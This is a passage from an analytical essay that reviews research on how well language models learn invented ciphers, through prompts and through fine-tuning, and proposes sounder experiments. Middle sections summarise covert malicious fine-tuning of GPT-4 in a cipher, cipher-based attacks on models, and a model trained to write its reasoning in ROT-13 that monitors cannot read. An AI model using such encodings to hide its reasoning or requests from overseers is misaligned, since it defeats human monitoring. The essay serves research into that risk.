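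Three sets of multiple-choice questions in the disguised languages provide the most relevant evidence about fluency. GPT-5.1 did best when it used the materials to translate a question into English and then answered the English version. It could extract some meaning from the enciphered text, but it did worse when it answered the original directly, despite having the same information. Two much smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, gained less from the materials when translating.

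### Whether GPT-5.1 could have undone the cipher

These results would mean something different if GPT-5.1 had deciphered the text first and then translated from ordinary Spanish or Hindi. To check this, Bafna and colleagues explicitly asked it to decipher text. They gave it 150 passages in disguised Hindi, French, Turkish, Telugu and Polish and told it to guess the language and the method of encipherment, recover the original text and then translate it.

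Polish was the only language the model often recognised, and even then it couldn't recover the text. Its attempts scored below 5 against the originals in all five languages on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how many word sequences two texts share. It frequently translated the dictionary meanings back into whatever language it had guessed, without working on the ciphertext. The final English translations averaged 36 on chrF, compared with 42 when the model simply used the materials. Without the materials, the average fell to 23, about the same as for unrelated English.

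The check gives good reason to think that secret codebreaking didn't produce the main results. Bafna and colleagues go further and conclude that language models are far from able to undo such a cipher when they don't know the language. One model's failure on 150 passages is weak evidence for that. They point out that codebreaking needs a lot of ciphertext, but Shannon estimated that about 28 letters are enough for English. An unknown language and extra accented letters would raise the requirement, though a long paragraph should still contain enough.

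The prompts may have leaked part of the key. They included a glossary of the proper names in each passage and their enciphered forms, so that the model could carry the names over into its translation. In a language written in the Latin alphabet, a few long names could reveal much of the cipher table. GPT-5.1 probably had enough information to break the cipher in many cases but failed to use it. Bafna and colleagues accept that a model might succeed with training, more specific instructions and more data.

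Newer models might also succeed without that help. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* summarizes CryptanalysisBench, in which five of them, including GPT-5.5, each broke between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes for which no practical attack was known. Cryptanalysis is a different task, but given these results, we can't safely assume from GPT-5.1's failure that the models of late 2026 would fail too.

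*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models can learn arbitrary ciphers from a prompt, without fine-tuning. Because it is an attack paper and not a controlled benchmark, it can't establish how reliably models learn them.

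## Checking that the model learned from the examples

A model's score can rise after it sees examples even if it has learned nothing about the cipher. A random key means the model can't recall the cipher, but the examples also show what kind of text to expect and what an answer should look like. Suppose the model must say whether an enciphered film review is positive or negative. Without examples, it may reply with a paragraph about codes and score zero. After a few examples, it may learn only to answer "positive" or "negative", which would raise its score to about 50%.

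Researchers distinguish between task retrieval and task learning. In task retrieval, also called task recognition, the model uses the examples to recognize a task from its training and applies what it learned then. In task learning, the model learns a new relationship between inputs and answers from the examples.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested this distinction in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. A model that only retrieves a task uses the inputs and answers in the examples but ignores which answer belongs to which input, so wrong pairings shouldn't hurt it. A model that learns from the examples needs the pairings to be right.

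They tried this on 16 classification datasets with models of 350 million to 175 billion parameters. In one condition, they gave the examples random labels, so only retrieval could help. The smallest GPT-3 model still scored about 10 points above chance with eight such examples, and using larger models or more examples helped little. In another condition, they removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, such as 0 and 1, which they reassigned for every prompt. Small models gained little from extra examples, but large ones kept improving. With 16 examples, two of the largest models did as well as with ordinary labels.

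*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the two processes depend on different attention heads, the parts of a network that pass information between positions in a text. Removing one set made models fail to recognise the task, while removing the other mainly lowered their accuracy.

Even when the labels are arbitrary, a model can still retrieve a task it already knows, because the inputs remain readable English. A model that sees film reviews labelled 0 and 1 can guess that the task is about sentiment. It then has to learn only which number means "positive", which is one bit of information. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the apparent learning in their tests could be an advanced form of recognition.

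### An irreversible cipher as the control

Fang, Mishra and colleagues tried to deal with this in *ICL CIPHERS* by changing the inputs and leaving the labels alone. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose a share of the model's vocabulary to swap. The units are tokens, so some are fragments of words.
2. Make a fixed table that gives each chosen word a different word from the same set, so that "school" always becomes "apple".
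3. Apply the table to the inputs in both the examples and the test question.
4. Make a second version that swaps the same words but picks a new random replacement each time, so that "school" becomes "apple" in one place and "river" in another.
5. Test the model on both versions and subtract the second accuracy from the first.

Only the first version is reversible. Both contain the same unswapped words, labels and layout, so retrieval should help about equally in each. If the model does better on the reversible version, it probably used the fixed table.

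The share of words swapped matters. If it is small, a model can still read most of the text, and if it is close to 100%, the model can't make sense of either version. Fang and colleagues found the widest gap for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon reviews when they swapped 40% to 60% of the vocabulary. Their main tests used 60% for Amazon reviews, 50% for film reviews (SST-2), 30% for choosing the right ending to a passage (HellaSwag) and 10% for working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande). They picked these rates to demonstrate the gap, so it would probably be smaller at other rates.

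Fang and colleagues also sorted the tokens into ten groups by frequency in Wikipedia and swapped only within groups. Models handle common words better than rare ones, so replacing "the" with an obscure surname would make the text harder for reasons unrelated to learning the table. The definition of the irreversible version says replacements come from all the swapped tokens and doesn't mention the groups, though presumably they applied there too. If they didn't, the irreversible text would contain more rare words, which could account for part of the gap.

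Finally, they chose examples that shared swapped words with the test question. If a test review contains the replacement for "terrible" and none of the examples do, the model cannot learn that swap from them. When a question had more swapped words than there were examples, they picked examples for a random selection of the words. Choosing examples entirely at random produced similar trends but noisier results.

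### What the comparison found

With 20 examples, Llama 3.1 8B labelled 64.7% of the irreversible Amazon reviews correctly and 72.3% of the reversible ones. With 50 examples, the figures were 72.5% and 82.6%.

Between 20 and 50 examples, accuracy rose by 10.3 points on the reversible reviews and by 7.8 points on the irreversible reviews, which served as the control because they had no table to learn. The gap between the two measures learning, and it grew by only 2.5 points. Without the control, the 10.3-point rise would overstate how much better the model got at the cipher.

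The table below shows the gap, in percentage points, for two sizes of Llama 3.1 with 5, 20 and 50 examples.

| Dataset | 8B: 5 | 8B: 20 | 8B: 50 | 70B: 5 | 70B: 20 | 70B: 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 4.7 | 7.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| SST-2 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| HellaSwag | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| WinoGrande | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

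Fang and colleagues also tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on all four datasets, with 20 examples each. The models scored higher with the reversible version in 13 of the 16 comparisons. Google's Gemma 2 showed no difference on WinoGrande and scored 0.5 points lower on HellaSwag, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 0.3 points lower on WinoGrande.

The paper marks 12 of the 13 gains as statistically significant, but the marks aren't a good guide to which gains are real. For example, it marks OLMo's gain of 0.2 points on HellaSwag as significant, with a p-value that rounds to 0.000. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the type of cipher had no effect.) That gain is about six more correct answers over three runs of roughly 1,000 questions. Even if no answer had changed for the worse, six improvements would give a p-value of about 0.03.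 The paper describes the test as a check of whether switching ciphers affected the predictions, so it may have detected that answers changed without showing that they improved. The results on the two sets of reviews look more solid, because all four models gained between 3 and 7.6 points on both.

On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, extra examples soon stopped widening the gap for the 8B model. This may be weak evidence about learning, because the model could barely do the tasks. It scored 32% to 34% on reversible HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%, and 54% to 56% on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%. Fang and colleagues suspected the complexity of the two datasets was the cause and tried swapping only nouns. The gap shrank on HellaSwag but grew on WinoGrande, so the result was inconclusive.

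The 70B model was more accurate overall but didn't show larger gaps. Its gap was smaller on Amazon reviews at every number of examples tested, and the comparison was mixed on the other datasets. This is surprising because Pan and colleagues found more learning in larger models. One possible reason is that the 70B model already got 82% of the irreversible Amazon reviews right with 50 examples, which left less room for improvement. But that can't be the whole explanation, because its gap was also smaller relative to its errors. With 50 examples, the 70B model made 21% fewer errors on the reversible version than on the irreversible one, compared with 37% fewer for the 8B model. The tasks also differ, since Pan and colleagues' models had to learn the meanings of a few labels, while the models here had to learn many swapped words. Two models from one family, neither trained to reason at length,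 are too few to show how this kind of learning changes with size.

### Whether the model deciphered anything

A gap between the scores on the reversible and irreversible versions shows that the model learned from the consistent swaps in the examples, but it doesn't necessarily show that the model worked out what any word meant. Suppose "terrible" always becomes "lantern". Several negative examples will then contain "lantern", and the model can label the next review containing it negative without connecting "lantern" to "terrible". Choosing examples that share swapped words with the test review makes this easier. The irreversible version also breaks the link between "lantern" and negative reviews, so subtracting its score doesn't remove the effect.

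Fang and colleagues looked for evidence of deciphering in the internal layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced 30 common words with 30 others and built prompts with 15 examples for each. They then used Logit Lens, which treats the output of an intermediate layer as if it came from the last one, to see how the model ranked possible next words just before each replacement. If "garden" had replaced "price", for example, the model at first ranked "price" above "garden". With more examples, its deeper layers came to rank "garden" higher. The researchers found no such trend with the irreversible cipher.

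The paper describes the evidence as weak and reports that the other probing methods didn't work. Repetition could also explain the result. Language models tend to assign higher probability to words that have already appeared several times in the prompt, and "garden" appeared repeatedly in the reversible version, while the irreversible version rarely used the same replacement twice for a given word. It would be useful to check whether the probability of "garden" rises more where "price" would fit than where it wouldn't.

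### Why examples barely helped with rare programming languages

Sharma and Chopra (2026) report a result in *EsoLang-Bench* that seems to contradict this one. They gave five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80 programming problems in each of five obscure languages. One of these, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, each a single character. In another, Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python but almost none in the obscure languages, and adding three solved examples to the prompt made no significant difference (p = 0.505). If the examples had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one measured would occur about half the time.

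Sharma and Chopra give the average gain as 0.8 percentage points, but their detailed results imply a gain of only 0.25 points, since the models solved 26 of 2,000 problems without the extra examples and 31 with them. A conference abstract for *EsoLang-Bench* concludes that in-context learning mainly activates what models already know from training and doesn't enable genuine learning.

That conclusion is stronger than the result supports. The prompt without the extra examples already contained full documentation for the language, including several worked programs, so the comparison only tested whether three more examples helped. Fang and colleagues gave the model the same number of examples in both versions and varied only whether it could learn anything from the swaps.

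The scoring also differed. A review has two possible labels, so a model that learns a few swapped words can get a few more reviews right. In EsoLang-Bench, a program had to pass all six of its tests to count, so a model that had learned most of Brainfuck but made one mistake in a program would usually get no credit. The models solved only problems in the easiest of four difficulty levels. Three extra examples didn't lead to a large jump in the number of problems solved, but the models may still have learned something from them.

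Sharma and Chopra write that they don't reveal solutions to test problems, but their listed examples have the same names and numbers as three test problems for each language. If these were the same problems, a model could have solved 3 out of 80 by copying, and even the small gain might not reflect learning.

In a follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let GPT-5.4 run and correct its programs. It solved 99.7% of the problems across four of the five languages. In two of the four, Brainfuck and Befunge-98, it often wrote Python code that generated the required program. This avoids much of the unfamiliar language, so they also tested the model when it had to write Brainfuck directly. It was given no solved examples but still solved 29 of the 80 problems, compared with 2 in the original test. Much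 of the earlier failure apparently came from having to write a perfect program without running it.

Examples have helped more with languages that resemble familiar ones. Wang, Amjith and colleagues checked a model's own solutions by hand and then added them to the prompt (*In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, 2025). This raised accuracy from 17% to 31% in Pyth and from 51% to 65% in Minipy. Sharma and Chopra point out that both languages derive from Python, so the examples may have helped the model apply what it had already learned about Python. Without a control like the irreversible cipher, we can't tell how much of the gain came from retrieval.

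The findings are compatible. Twenty to fifty examples can help a model use some swapped words in a task it already understands, while three can be too few to help it write correct programs in an unfamiliar language.

### From swapped words to swapped letters

The word-swapping results apply only partly to letter ciphers, because a word-swapping key is much larger. Llama 3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and a table that swaps 60% of them holds more than half a million bits of information, even with swaps restricted to words of similar frequency. A letter key holds about 88 bits. A few sentences can reveal nearly all of a letter key, but no prompt of 50 reviews could reveal the whole word table, so a model can learn only the entries that come up in the prompt.

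Letter keys also carry over to new words. A model that has learned a letter key from "copper ore" can use it to decode "creep", whereas knowing that "school" becomes "apple" doesn't help with "teacher". Experimenters can therefore test a letter cipher on words not in the examples, and success would rule out the possibility that the model had only memorised whole words.

Letter ciphers are harder in other ways, because the model has to deal with the spelling of tokens and has no ordinary words to help it guess the meaning. Fang and colleagues always left some words readable, and the gap shrank when they swapped more than about 70% of the vocabulary. Their models also answered with a label or an option, so we can't tell from the results whether a model could write in a cipher. A model could do well on either word or letter ciphers and badly on the other kind.

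Existing letter-level studies don't fill this gap. *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* tests letter substitution from example pairs, but it uses small networks trained for that purpose. Bafna and colleagues worked with disguised languages, but their task also required translation.

An experimenter could adapt the control to letters by encoding the examples twice, once with a fixed key and once with a new random letter at every position. But a model that does better with the fixed key may not have learned that key from the examples, because it could have broken the test message without them. In a second control, the model would get examples in one random key and a test message in another. The examples would still show that the cipher replaces letters one by one, but their key would not decode the test message. If the model does just as well as it does with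 examples in the right key, it is probably codebreaking or guessing.

Wrong answers in this second control can also be evidence of learning. A model that has learned the examples' key may apply it to the test message and produce a string of nonsense that the experimenter can work out in advance. If the model's answer matches that string, it must have taken the key from the examples, because knowing English would not help it produce that nonsense.

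## Teaching the cipher by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can store a cipher's key in a model's weights, so the prompt doesn't have to include it. Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4 and a substitution cipher with a random key. They were studying the misuse of fine-tuning, but they taught the cipher in a separate first stage that used only harmless text, and they measured what the model learned from that stage.

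### GPT-4 and a random alphabet

GPT-4 couldn't decode the cipher when given 25 examples in the prompt. Halawi and colleagues then enciphered 20,000 everyday requests from a public dataset, along with answers GPT-4 had written, and trained GPT-4 on the resulting 21 million tokens once. Because the answers were GPT-4's own, the training probably taught it little besides the cipher.

They then tested the model on ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions. The questions and options were in cipher, and the model had to answer in cipher without first writing out a translation. It got 80.5% right. A model trained on a tenth as many examples got 67.2%.

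Most of the training examples included a translation of the request, the answer or both. To test whether the translations helped, Halawi and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same 20,000 requests and answers without any translations. It scored 84.0%, which surprised them. No example in that run paired ciphertext with its meaning, so the model had to learn the key from patterns in the ciphertext, much as a codebreaker does. The training text contained millions of letters, which gave the model plenty of data.

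The gap of 3.5 points isn't enough to conclude that translations do harm. It is about twice the standard error from the choice of questions, so that choice is unlikely to explain it, but another training run could have changed either score. In a small comparison of written answers, Halawi and colleagues preferred those of the model trained with translations, so the model that was better at picking the right option may be worse at writing.

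The 25-example trial isn't a proper baseline for the fine-tuning results because it tested whether GPT-4 could work out the key from examples, while ARC-Challenge tested whether the trained model could answer questions in a cipher it had practised. Before training, GPT-4 might have done much better if it had been given the whole table in its prompt and room to write out each letter. It could already do some decoding this way, since it decoded about a third of the words in the shift-cipher tests when it wrote one letter per line.

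The same training failed with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which stayed close to chance on the enciphered science questions. Halawi and colleagues describe the fine-tuned GPT-4's score with the cipher as approaching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score in plain English, so the smaller model had enough scientific knowledge to answer most of these questions but couldn't do so in the cipher.

### The share of ability carried over

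A score of 80.5% is hard to interpret without knowing how the model does in English. If GPT-4 scored 82% in English, the cipher would cost it almost nothing, whereas a drop from 98% would be substantial. Guessing also earns marks. We can allow for both by calculating the share of ability carried over:

share carried over = (cipher score − chance) / (plain score − chance)

The share is 0 for a model that only guesses in cipher and 1 for a model that does as well in cipher as in English. Subtracting chance matters most for weak models. A model that scores 65% in English and 25% in cipher on questions with four options has kept none of its ability, because guessing alone would score 25%. Without the subtraction, its share would be 38%.

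Halawi and colleagues chart GPT-4's score in plain English but don't state it in their discussion. We can still calculate a minimum because the score can't exceed 100%. The figures below are for four options, with chance at 25%.

| Training examples | Score in cipher | Minimum share carried over |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000, most with translations | 67.2% | 56% |
| 20,000, most with translations | 80.5% | 74% |
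| 20,000, no translations | 84.0% | 79% |

The minimums are probably close to the true shares. If GPT-4 scored 95% in English, the share in the middle row would be 79% instead of 74%. So GPT-4 kept at least about three-quarters of its performance on these questions when the alphabet changed.

That result applies only to multiple-choice science questions. A model may be able to choose between four options after reading only some of the words, so the share doesn't measure whether it could write an accurate paragraph. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share was close to zero, whatever its exact score in English.

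### A 70-billion-parameter model that reasons in ROT-13

Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, taught a model to write its reasoning in ROT-13 and its answers in English. (Ching Fang is a different person from the first author of *ICL CIPHERS*.) They wanted reasoning that people couldn't read at a glance so they could test tools for reading it from the model's internal activity.

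Fang and Marks tried prompting first. Four open-weight models (Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Qwen3) couldn't produce legible ROT-13 reasoning even for "What is the capital of Hawaii?", though at least one of the prompts contained the letter table and a solved example. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku could, but its weights aren't public, so they couldn't use it in their study.

The training data came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. The model answered real users' prompts, and a program converted its reasoning to ROT-13 but left its answers unchanged. The model then went through the 85,500 samples twice, except for a small set held back for checking. This took about 25 hours on five Nvidia H200 processors.

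They tested it on 50 questions that each needed two intermediate steps. For example, to name the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, the model has to identify Sally Ride, then California, then Sacramento. It gave the expected answer to 72% of the questions. Its decoded reasoning named the right person in 73.5% of cases and the right state in 83.7%, allowing for small spelling mistakes.

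With only 50 questions, a score of 72% is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 58% to 83%. Fang and Marks had another model write most of the answer key, and at least eight of the answers are wrong. For example, Elizabeth Blackwell, who appears twice, was born in England, not New York, and Ken Kesey was born in Colorado, not Oregon. A model that gave everyone's true birthplace would score at most about 84%, so unless the tested model shared the mistakes, some of the missing 28 points are due to the answer key and not to ROT-13.

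We can't calculate what share of the original model's correct answers carried over, because it wasn't run on the same questions in English. The chance score is also higher than it looks, because Albany is the listed answer to nine questions. A model that always answered "Albany" would score about 18%.

Whether the model got the final answer right depended more on how closely it had spelled the state's name than the person's. State names are more common in training text than most people's names, so the model could have memorised the ROT-13 forms of familiar words and been less sure of individual letters. But the reason could also just be that the capital follows from the state, so a misspelled person's name matters little once the model has the state.

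Fang and Marks also used Logit Lens to read the model's intermediate layers. When the model wrote a word in ROT-13, the readings from its middle-to-late layers were often the same word in English. The effect was strongest around layer 58 of 80. On a question about the US president in 1905, the readings included "Roosevelt", "New York" and "Albany" while the visible text was in ROT-13.

This is better evidence than the Logit Lens result in *ICL CIPHERS*, where repeated words in the prompt might have explained the pattern. Roosevelt and Albany don't appear in the question, so the model wasn't repeating them from there. Fang and Marks found further support with a separate method, which compared the model's internal activity for a name in English with its activity during the enciphered reasoning. The similarity peaked where the reasoning mentioned that name.

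Fang and Marks also reconstructed much of the reasoning without the key. They kept only the layer's high-confidence readings, had a small language model turn the fragments into a paragraph, and had a larger one compare the result with the true text. The reconstructions scored well above mismatched pairs of transcripts.

So the model seems to have kept thinking in something close to English and learned to convert the result as it wrote, which fits the idea that training mostly connected the cipher to existing abilities. The researchers caution that they trained the model on translations of its own reasoning and adjusted only a small set of added weights, and that both choices favour a solution that leaves the model's processing of English intact. A model that developed a code under other kinds of training might not keep English words in its layers.

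ROT-13 is also a known cipher. In CipherBank, Li and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B which encryption method they had used, and it still decoded only 4.6% of the ROT-13 texts perfectly. Qwen2.5-72B decoded 12.6% and DeepSeek-V3 41.6%. These scores are low but not zero, so the training may have strengthened a partly learned skill. The models that failed with prompting also don't include the one that Fang and Marks fine-tuned, although that model derives from Llama 3.3, so we can't compare the same model before and after fine-tuning.

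### Enciphered text for privacy

More evidence comes from privacy research, where teaching models ciphers has a practical use. A hospital or bank may want to use a company's model without sending it readable records. If the model could work in a private code, the customer could encode each request and decode the reply. *Selective Token-Level Cryptographic Redaction for Privacy-Preserving Clinical Deployment of Large Language Models* (2026), which applies ciphers to medical text, describes the difficulty of hiding the content while keeping enough of its regularities for a model to learn from.

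Kim and Kang (2026), in *AlienLM*, report the fullest set of results. Their cipher swaps tokens instead of letters. In their toy example, "come" is swapped with "world" and "here" with "cup", so "come here" becomes "world cup". They fine-tuned four open models from 2024 on 450,000 enciphered requests and answers, a third of them in maths and programming, and tested the models on seven benchmarks.

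They made the code easier to learn by pairing tokens that look different but that language models treat as related. For instance, 17 might be swapped with 16. They also trained the models on a code that paired tokens at random, which is closer to an invented cipher. The table gives average scores for both codes. I take chance to be 25%, since the models averaged between 24.8% and 26.1% on enciphered text before fine-tuning.

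| Model | Plain English | Related tokens | Share | Random tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 64.8% | 52.9% | 70% | 37.0% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.6% | 57.3% | 80% | 31.2% | 15% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 73.5% | 62.1% | 76% | 48.6% | 49% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.2% | 56.6% | 72% | 50.2% | 57% |

Kim and Kang report that the models retain 82% to 87% of their plain score when the cipher uses related tokens, and 48% to 73% when it uses random ones. These figures don't subtract chance, so even an untrained Llama gets 38%. Subtracting chance makes the random code look much harder, with Qwen 2.5 7B's retention falling from 48% to 15%.

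Some odd results don't show up in the averages. After training on random tokens, Qwen 2.5 14B solved 73% of the enciphered maths word problems in GSM8K, the same as in English. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 23%, which is no better than guessing, so with that test alone it would have appeared to have learned nothing. Qwen must have been able to read the enciphered word problems to solve them, so its trouble with MMLU probably had a narrower cause, perhaps the way the test requires models to answer.

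### What the plain-English control should be

With the easier code, both Qwen models did better on GSM8K in cipher than in English. The larger one scored 81% in cipher and 73% in English. A cipher can't make arithmetic easier, so the training must have taught the models something besides the cipher. Most likely, the 150,000 examples in maths and programming taught them how to solve such problems or how to present their answers.

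The control should therefore be a copy of the model given the same training in plain English, rather than the untrained model. Kim and Kang give one such figure for Llama 3 8B, which averaged 62.4% in English after ordinary fine-tuning, down from 64.8% before it. Using 62.4% as the plain score raises Llama's share for the easier code from 70% to 75%.

Researchers who can edit the tables that connect a model's tokens to its internal activity can line up the swapped tokens with the originals directly, which gives a ceiling for performance on enciphered text. Llama 3 8B scored 62.4% this way, matching the control. Almost all of the loss in the ordinary fine-tuning runs therefore came from imperfect learning of the code, not from the code making questions impossible to answer.

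The subjects covered in the training material also affect how well a model works in cipher. When Kim and Kang removed the maths and programming examples, Llama's GSM8K score in cipher fell from 55.5% to 41.7%, and its programming score fell from 37.4% to 25.0%. What a model learns about a cipher from ordinary conversation carries over only partly to other subjects. This is expected with a token code, since a model can't learn a replacement it never sees in training.

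The three models Kim and Kang tested also did worse at writing. When summarizing long government reports, they kept 81%, 73% and 49% of their plain-English scores, which measure how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. Qwen 2.5 7B's score fell the most, although it had kept the highest share of its plain-English score on the seven benchmarks.

### Why letters were harder than words

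Kim and Kang included one letter-level code, a version of ROT-13 that also changes digits and punctuation. All four models trained on it as much as on the other codes. Their average scores were between 23% and 24%, which is chance level, and they solved none of the maths problems.

A random table for Llama 3's whole vocabulary holds roughly two million bits, while the letter key holds at most a few hundred, even with digits and punctuation. The models learned a good part of the table but failed with the letter key, so the size of the key wasn't the obstacle. Kim and Kang attribute the failure to tokenization, since only the letter code breaks the text into unfamiliar fragments.

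That can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama both learned letter ciphers. Model size could be another factor, since GPT-3.5 Turbo failed where GPT-4 succeeded.

But the experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether model size matters. Fang and Marks enciphered only the reasoning, so their model never had to read an enciphered question. They also used a learning rate 50 times as high as Kim and Kang's, though their training method usually calls for higher rates. Smaller models might learn a letter cipher with different settings. Testing the effect of size would require training several sizes of one model on the same random alphabet, with the settings tuned for each, and none of these studies did that.

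### Whether "quickly" is the right word

By some measures, GPT-4 learned the cipher quickly. It went through the training text only once, and the text's 21 million tokens are a tiny fraction of what a large model is originally trained on. Training in the other studies took between half a day and about a day on a few processors. Kim and Kang estimate that one of their runs cost $100 to $150.

GPT-4 learned the cipher slowly, given how little there was to learn. The key holds 88 bits, and a person with the table could start decoding at once. After about two million tokens of practice in the smaller run, GPT-4 still got 32.8% of the questions wrong. The larger run cut this to 19.5%, so the smaller run's 2,000 examples had not been enough for it to learn all it could.

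The published scores cover only two amounts of training data, so they don't show how quickly the model learned. They are consistent with a score of 60% after 200 examples, which would mean that most of the learning happened almost immediately. They are also consistent with a score of 26% at that point, which would mean that the model needed many hundreds of examples before it learned anything useful.

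The number of examples is a poor measure of the amount of training because examples vary in length and can be repeated. They averaged about 1,050 tokens for Halawi and colleagues and about 620 for Kim and Kang, while Fang and Marks allowed up to 2,048. Kim and Kang say in one place that they trained on about 10 million tokens, but 450,000 examples averaging 620 tokens come to about 280 million, the figure they give elsewhere.

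Kim and Kang ran the only test here that separates the effect of more training from the effect of more varied examples. They trained Llama 3 8B on 50,000, 150,000 or all 450,000 examples for the same number of steps, so it saw the smaller sets repeatedly. The average scores were 45.4%, 50.6% and 51.8%. Halfway through the largest run, after roughly 225,000 different examples, the score was 48.6%, lower than the 50.6% from 150,000 examples and twice as many steps. Beyond 150,000 examples, training longer on the same text helped more than adding new text.

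GPT-4 learned the cipher "quickly" if that means with little training by the standards of language models. The claim doesn't hold for models in general, since GPT-3.5 Turbo learned almost nothing from the same training and four smaller models learned nothing from much longer training.

### Designing a sound test

None of these studies was designed to measure how well models learn an invented alphabet, so none includes all the comparisons needed to do so. An experimenter could make most of those comparisons by training separate copies of one model on four versions of the same requests and answers.

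| Version of the training text | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Enciphered with random key A | The cipher lesson itself |
| Plain English | Shows what practice with these requests does without a cipher |
| A new random letter at every position | Shows what the model gains from the form of the answers alone |
| Enciphered with random key B | Shows whether key A was unusually easy or hard |

Before training, the original model should take the same test as the trained copies, once with no help and once with the full table in the prompt and plenty of room to write.

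Each cipher lesson should come in several sizes, such as 200, 2,000 and 20,000 examples. The experimenter could train a model on each size twice, once for a single pass and once for a fixed number of steps. The single-pass runs would show how much text a model needs, and the fixed-step runs would show whether new examples help more than repeated ones. Doing each run two or three times, with the examples in a different order, would show whether a gap like the one between 80.5% and 84.0% is larger than the variation between runs.

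The test questions should come from a different source than the training requests, and the experimenter should search the unenciphered training text for them. Some questions should depend on made-up names, which a model can't have memorised in enciphered form. For example, the experimenter could tell the model that Mr Vorquil owns a red boat and Ms Tabdex a blue one, then ask who owns the blue one. To answer, the model has to spell "Tabdex" correctly in cipher.

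The experimenter should also give the copy that learned key A the test in key B, with no further training. A score near chance would mean that it had learned one alphabet and not a general skill of reading ciphers. The experimenter could then train it on key B and count how many examples it needs. If it reaches 70% after 500 examples and a fresh copy needs 2,000, training on key A taught it something about ciphers in general.

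There is little evidence so far that learning transfers between keys. Kim and Kang trained five copies of Llama 3 8B, each on a different token key, and their averages were almost the same, at about 51% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. A single copy trained on all five keys at once averaged 41%. Kim and Kang describe this as some transfer between keys, since it is higher than the 37% for a random code. But the comparison is uneven, because the five keys paired related tokens and the random code did not. The model had also trained on every key in the test, so a sixth key would have been a better check.

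To teach the general skill on purpose, an experimenter would change the key constantly. *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* draws a new key for each training prompt, so the network can't rely on memorising one and has to work out each key from the examples. However, that network starts with no knowledge of English, and the same training might have very different results with a model that already knows English.

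The jumbled version of the training text matters because chance, 25%, may not be the right floor. Jumbling preserves the spaces between words, so a model could still learn to favour options of a certain length. Suppose the copy trained in plain English scores 90% in English, the copy trained on key A scores 75% in cipher, and the copy trained on jumbled text scores 35% on the same enciphered questions. The share carried over is 77% with a floor of 25%, and 73% with a floor of 35%. The second estimate is better because the extra ten points didn't come from reading the cipher.

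## Deciding whether training revealed an ability or created one

GPT-4 couldn't decode a random alphabet from examples in its prompt, but after fine-tuning it could answer questions in one. Those results alone don't show whether fine-tuning revealed an existing ability or created a new one. To tell, we need to know what it would mean for the model to have had the ability before fine-tuning, and what evidence would differ if it had.

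### What a latent ability would be

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt an old philosophical account of human abilities to language models. On their account, roughly, a model can do a task if it would reliably succeed if it tried. A model counts as trying to decode a message if decoding is the best explanation of its output, whether or not it has anything like an intention.

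They also propose testing this by checking that the output changes when the experimenter changes something that matters to the task, and stays the same when the change doesn't matter. GPT-4 wrote "own" when the encoded word was "owl", so on that sentence it was at least partly guessing the likely word. But replacing "decode" with "decipher" in the instructions shouldn't change the answer.

On this account, a model has an ability if it succeeds reliably, and for the right reason, in at least one set-up. The prompt, the sampling settings and even the tokenizer are background conditions that an experimenter may vary to find the best result. If a model decodes well only when there are spaces between the letters, it can still decode, even though the test without spaces failed to show it.

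Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its weights and architecture, so on their view fine-tuning produces a second model, whose successes don't belong to the first. Being able to do a task is therefore different from being able to learn it. Most adults could learn to read Braille but can't read it now. Similarly, a model can do a task if its present weights would succeed under some prompt, and it could learn the task if further training would produce other weights that succeed.

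*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs) brings it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training for it. On either definition, success after fine-tuning doesn't prove that an ability was latent, though Harding and Sharadin accept such success as indirect evidence when the fine-tuning takes very little computing compared with the original training.

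GPT-4's weights couldn't have contained the key to an invented cipher when it was first trained, because the key didn't exist yet. It's therefore more useful to ask whether the model could have used the cipher if given the key. A model has latent competence in an invented cipher if it fails in one set-up but would reliably succeed in another, with the whole key in the prompt and its weights unchanged.

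*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by a model's probability of solving them, from practically impossible to reliably solvable, with a variable region between. In the shift-cipher tests, GPT-4 was in that middle region before fine-tuning when it could write out each letter, but it showed little sign of fluency. The fine-tuned model's task required something much closer to fluency.

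### The case that training revealed it

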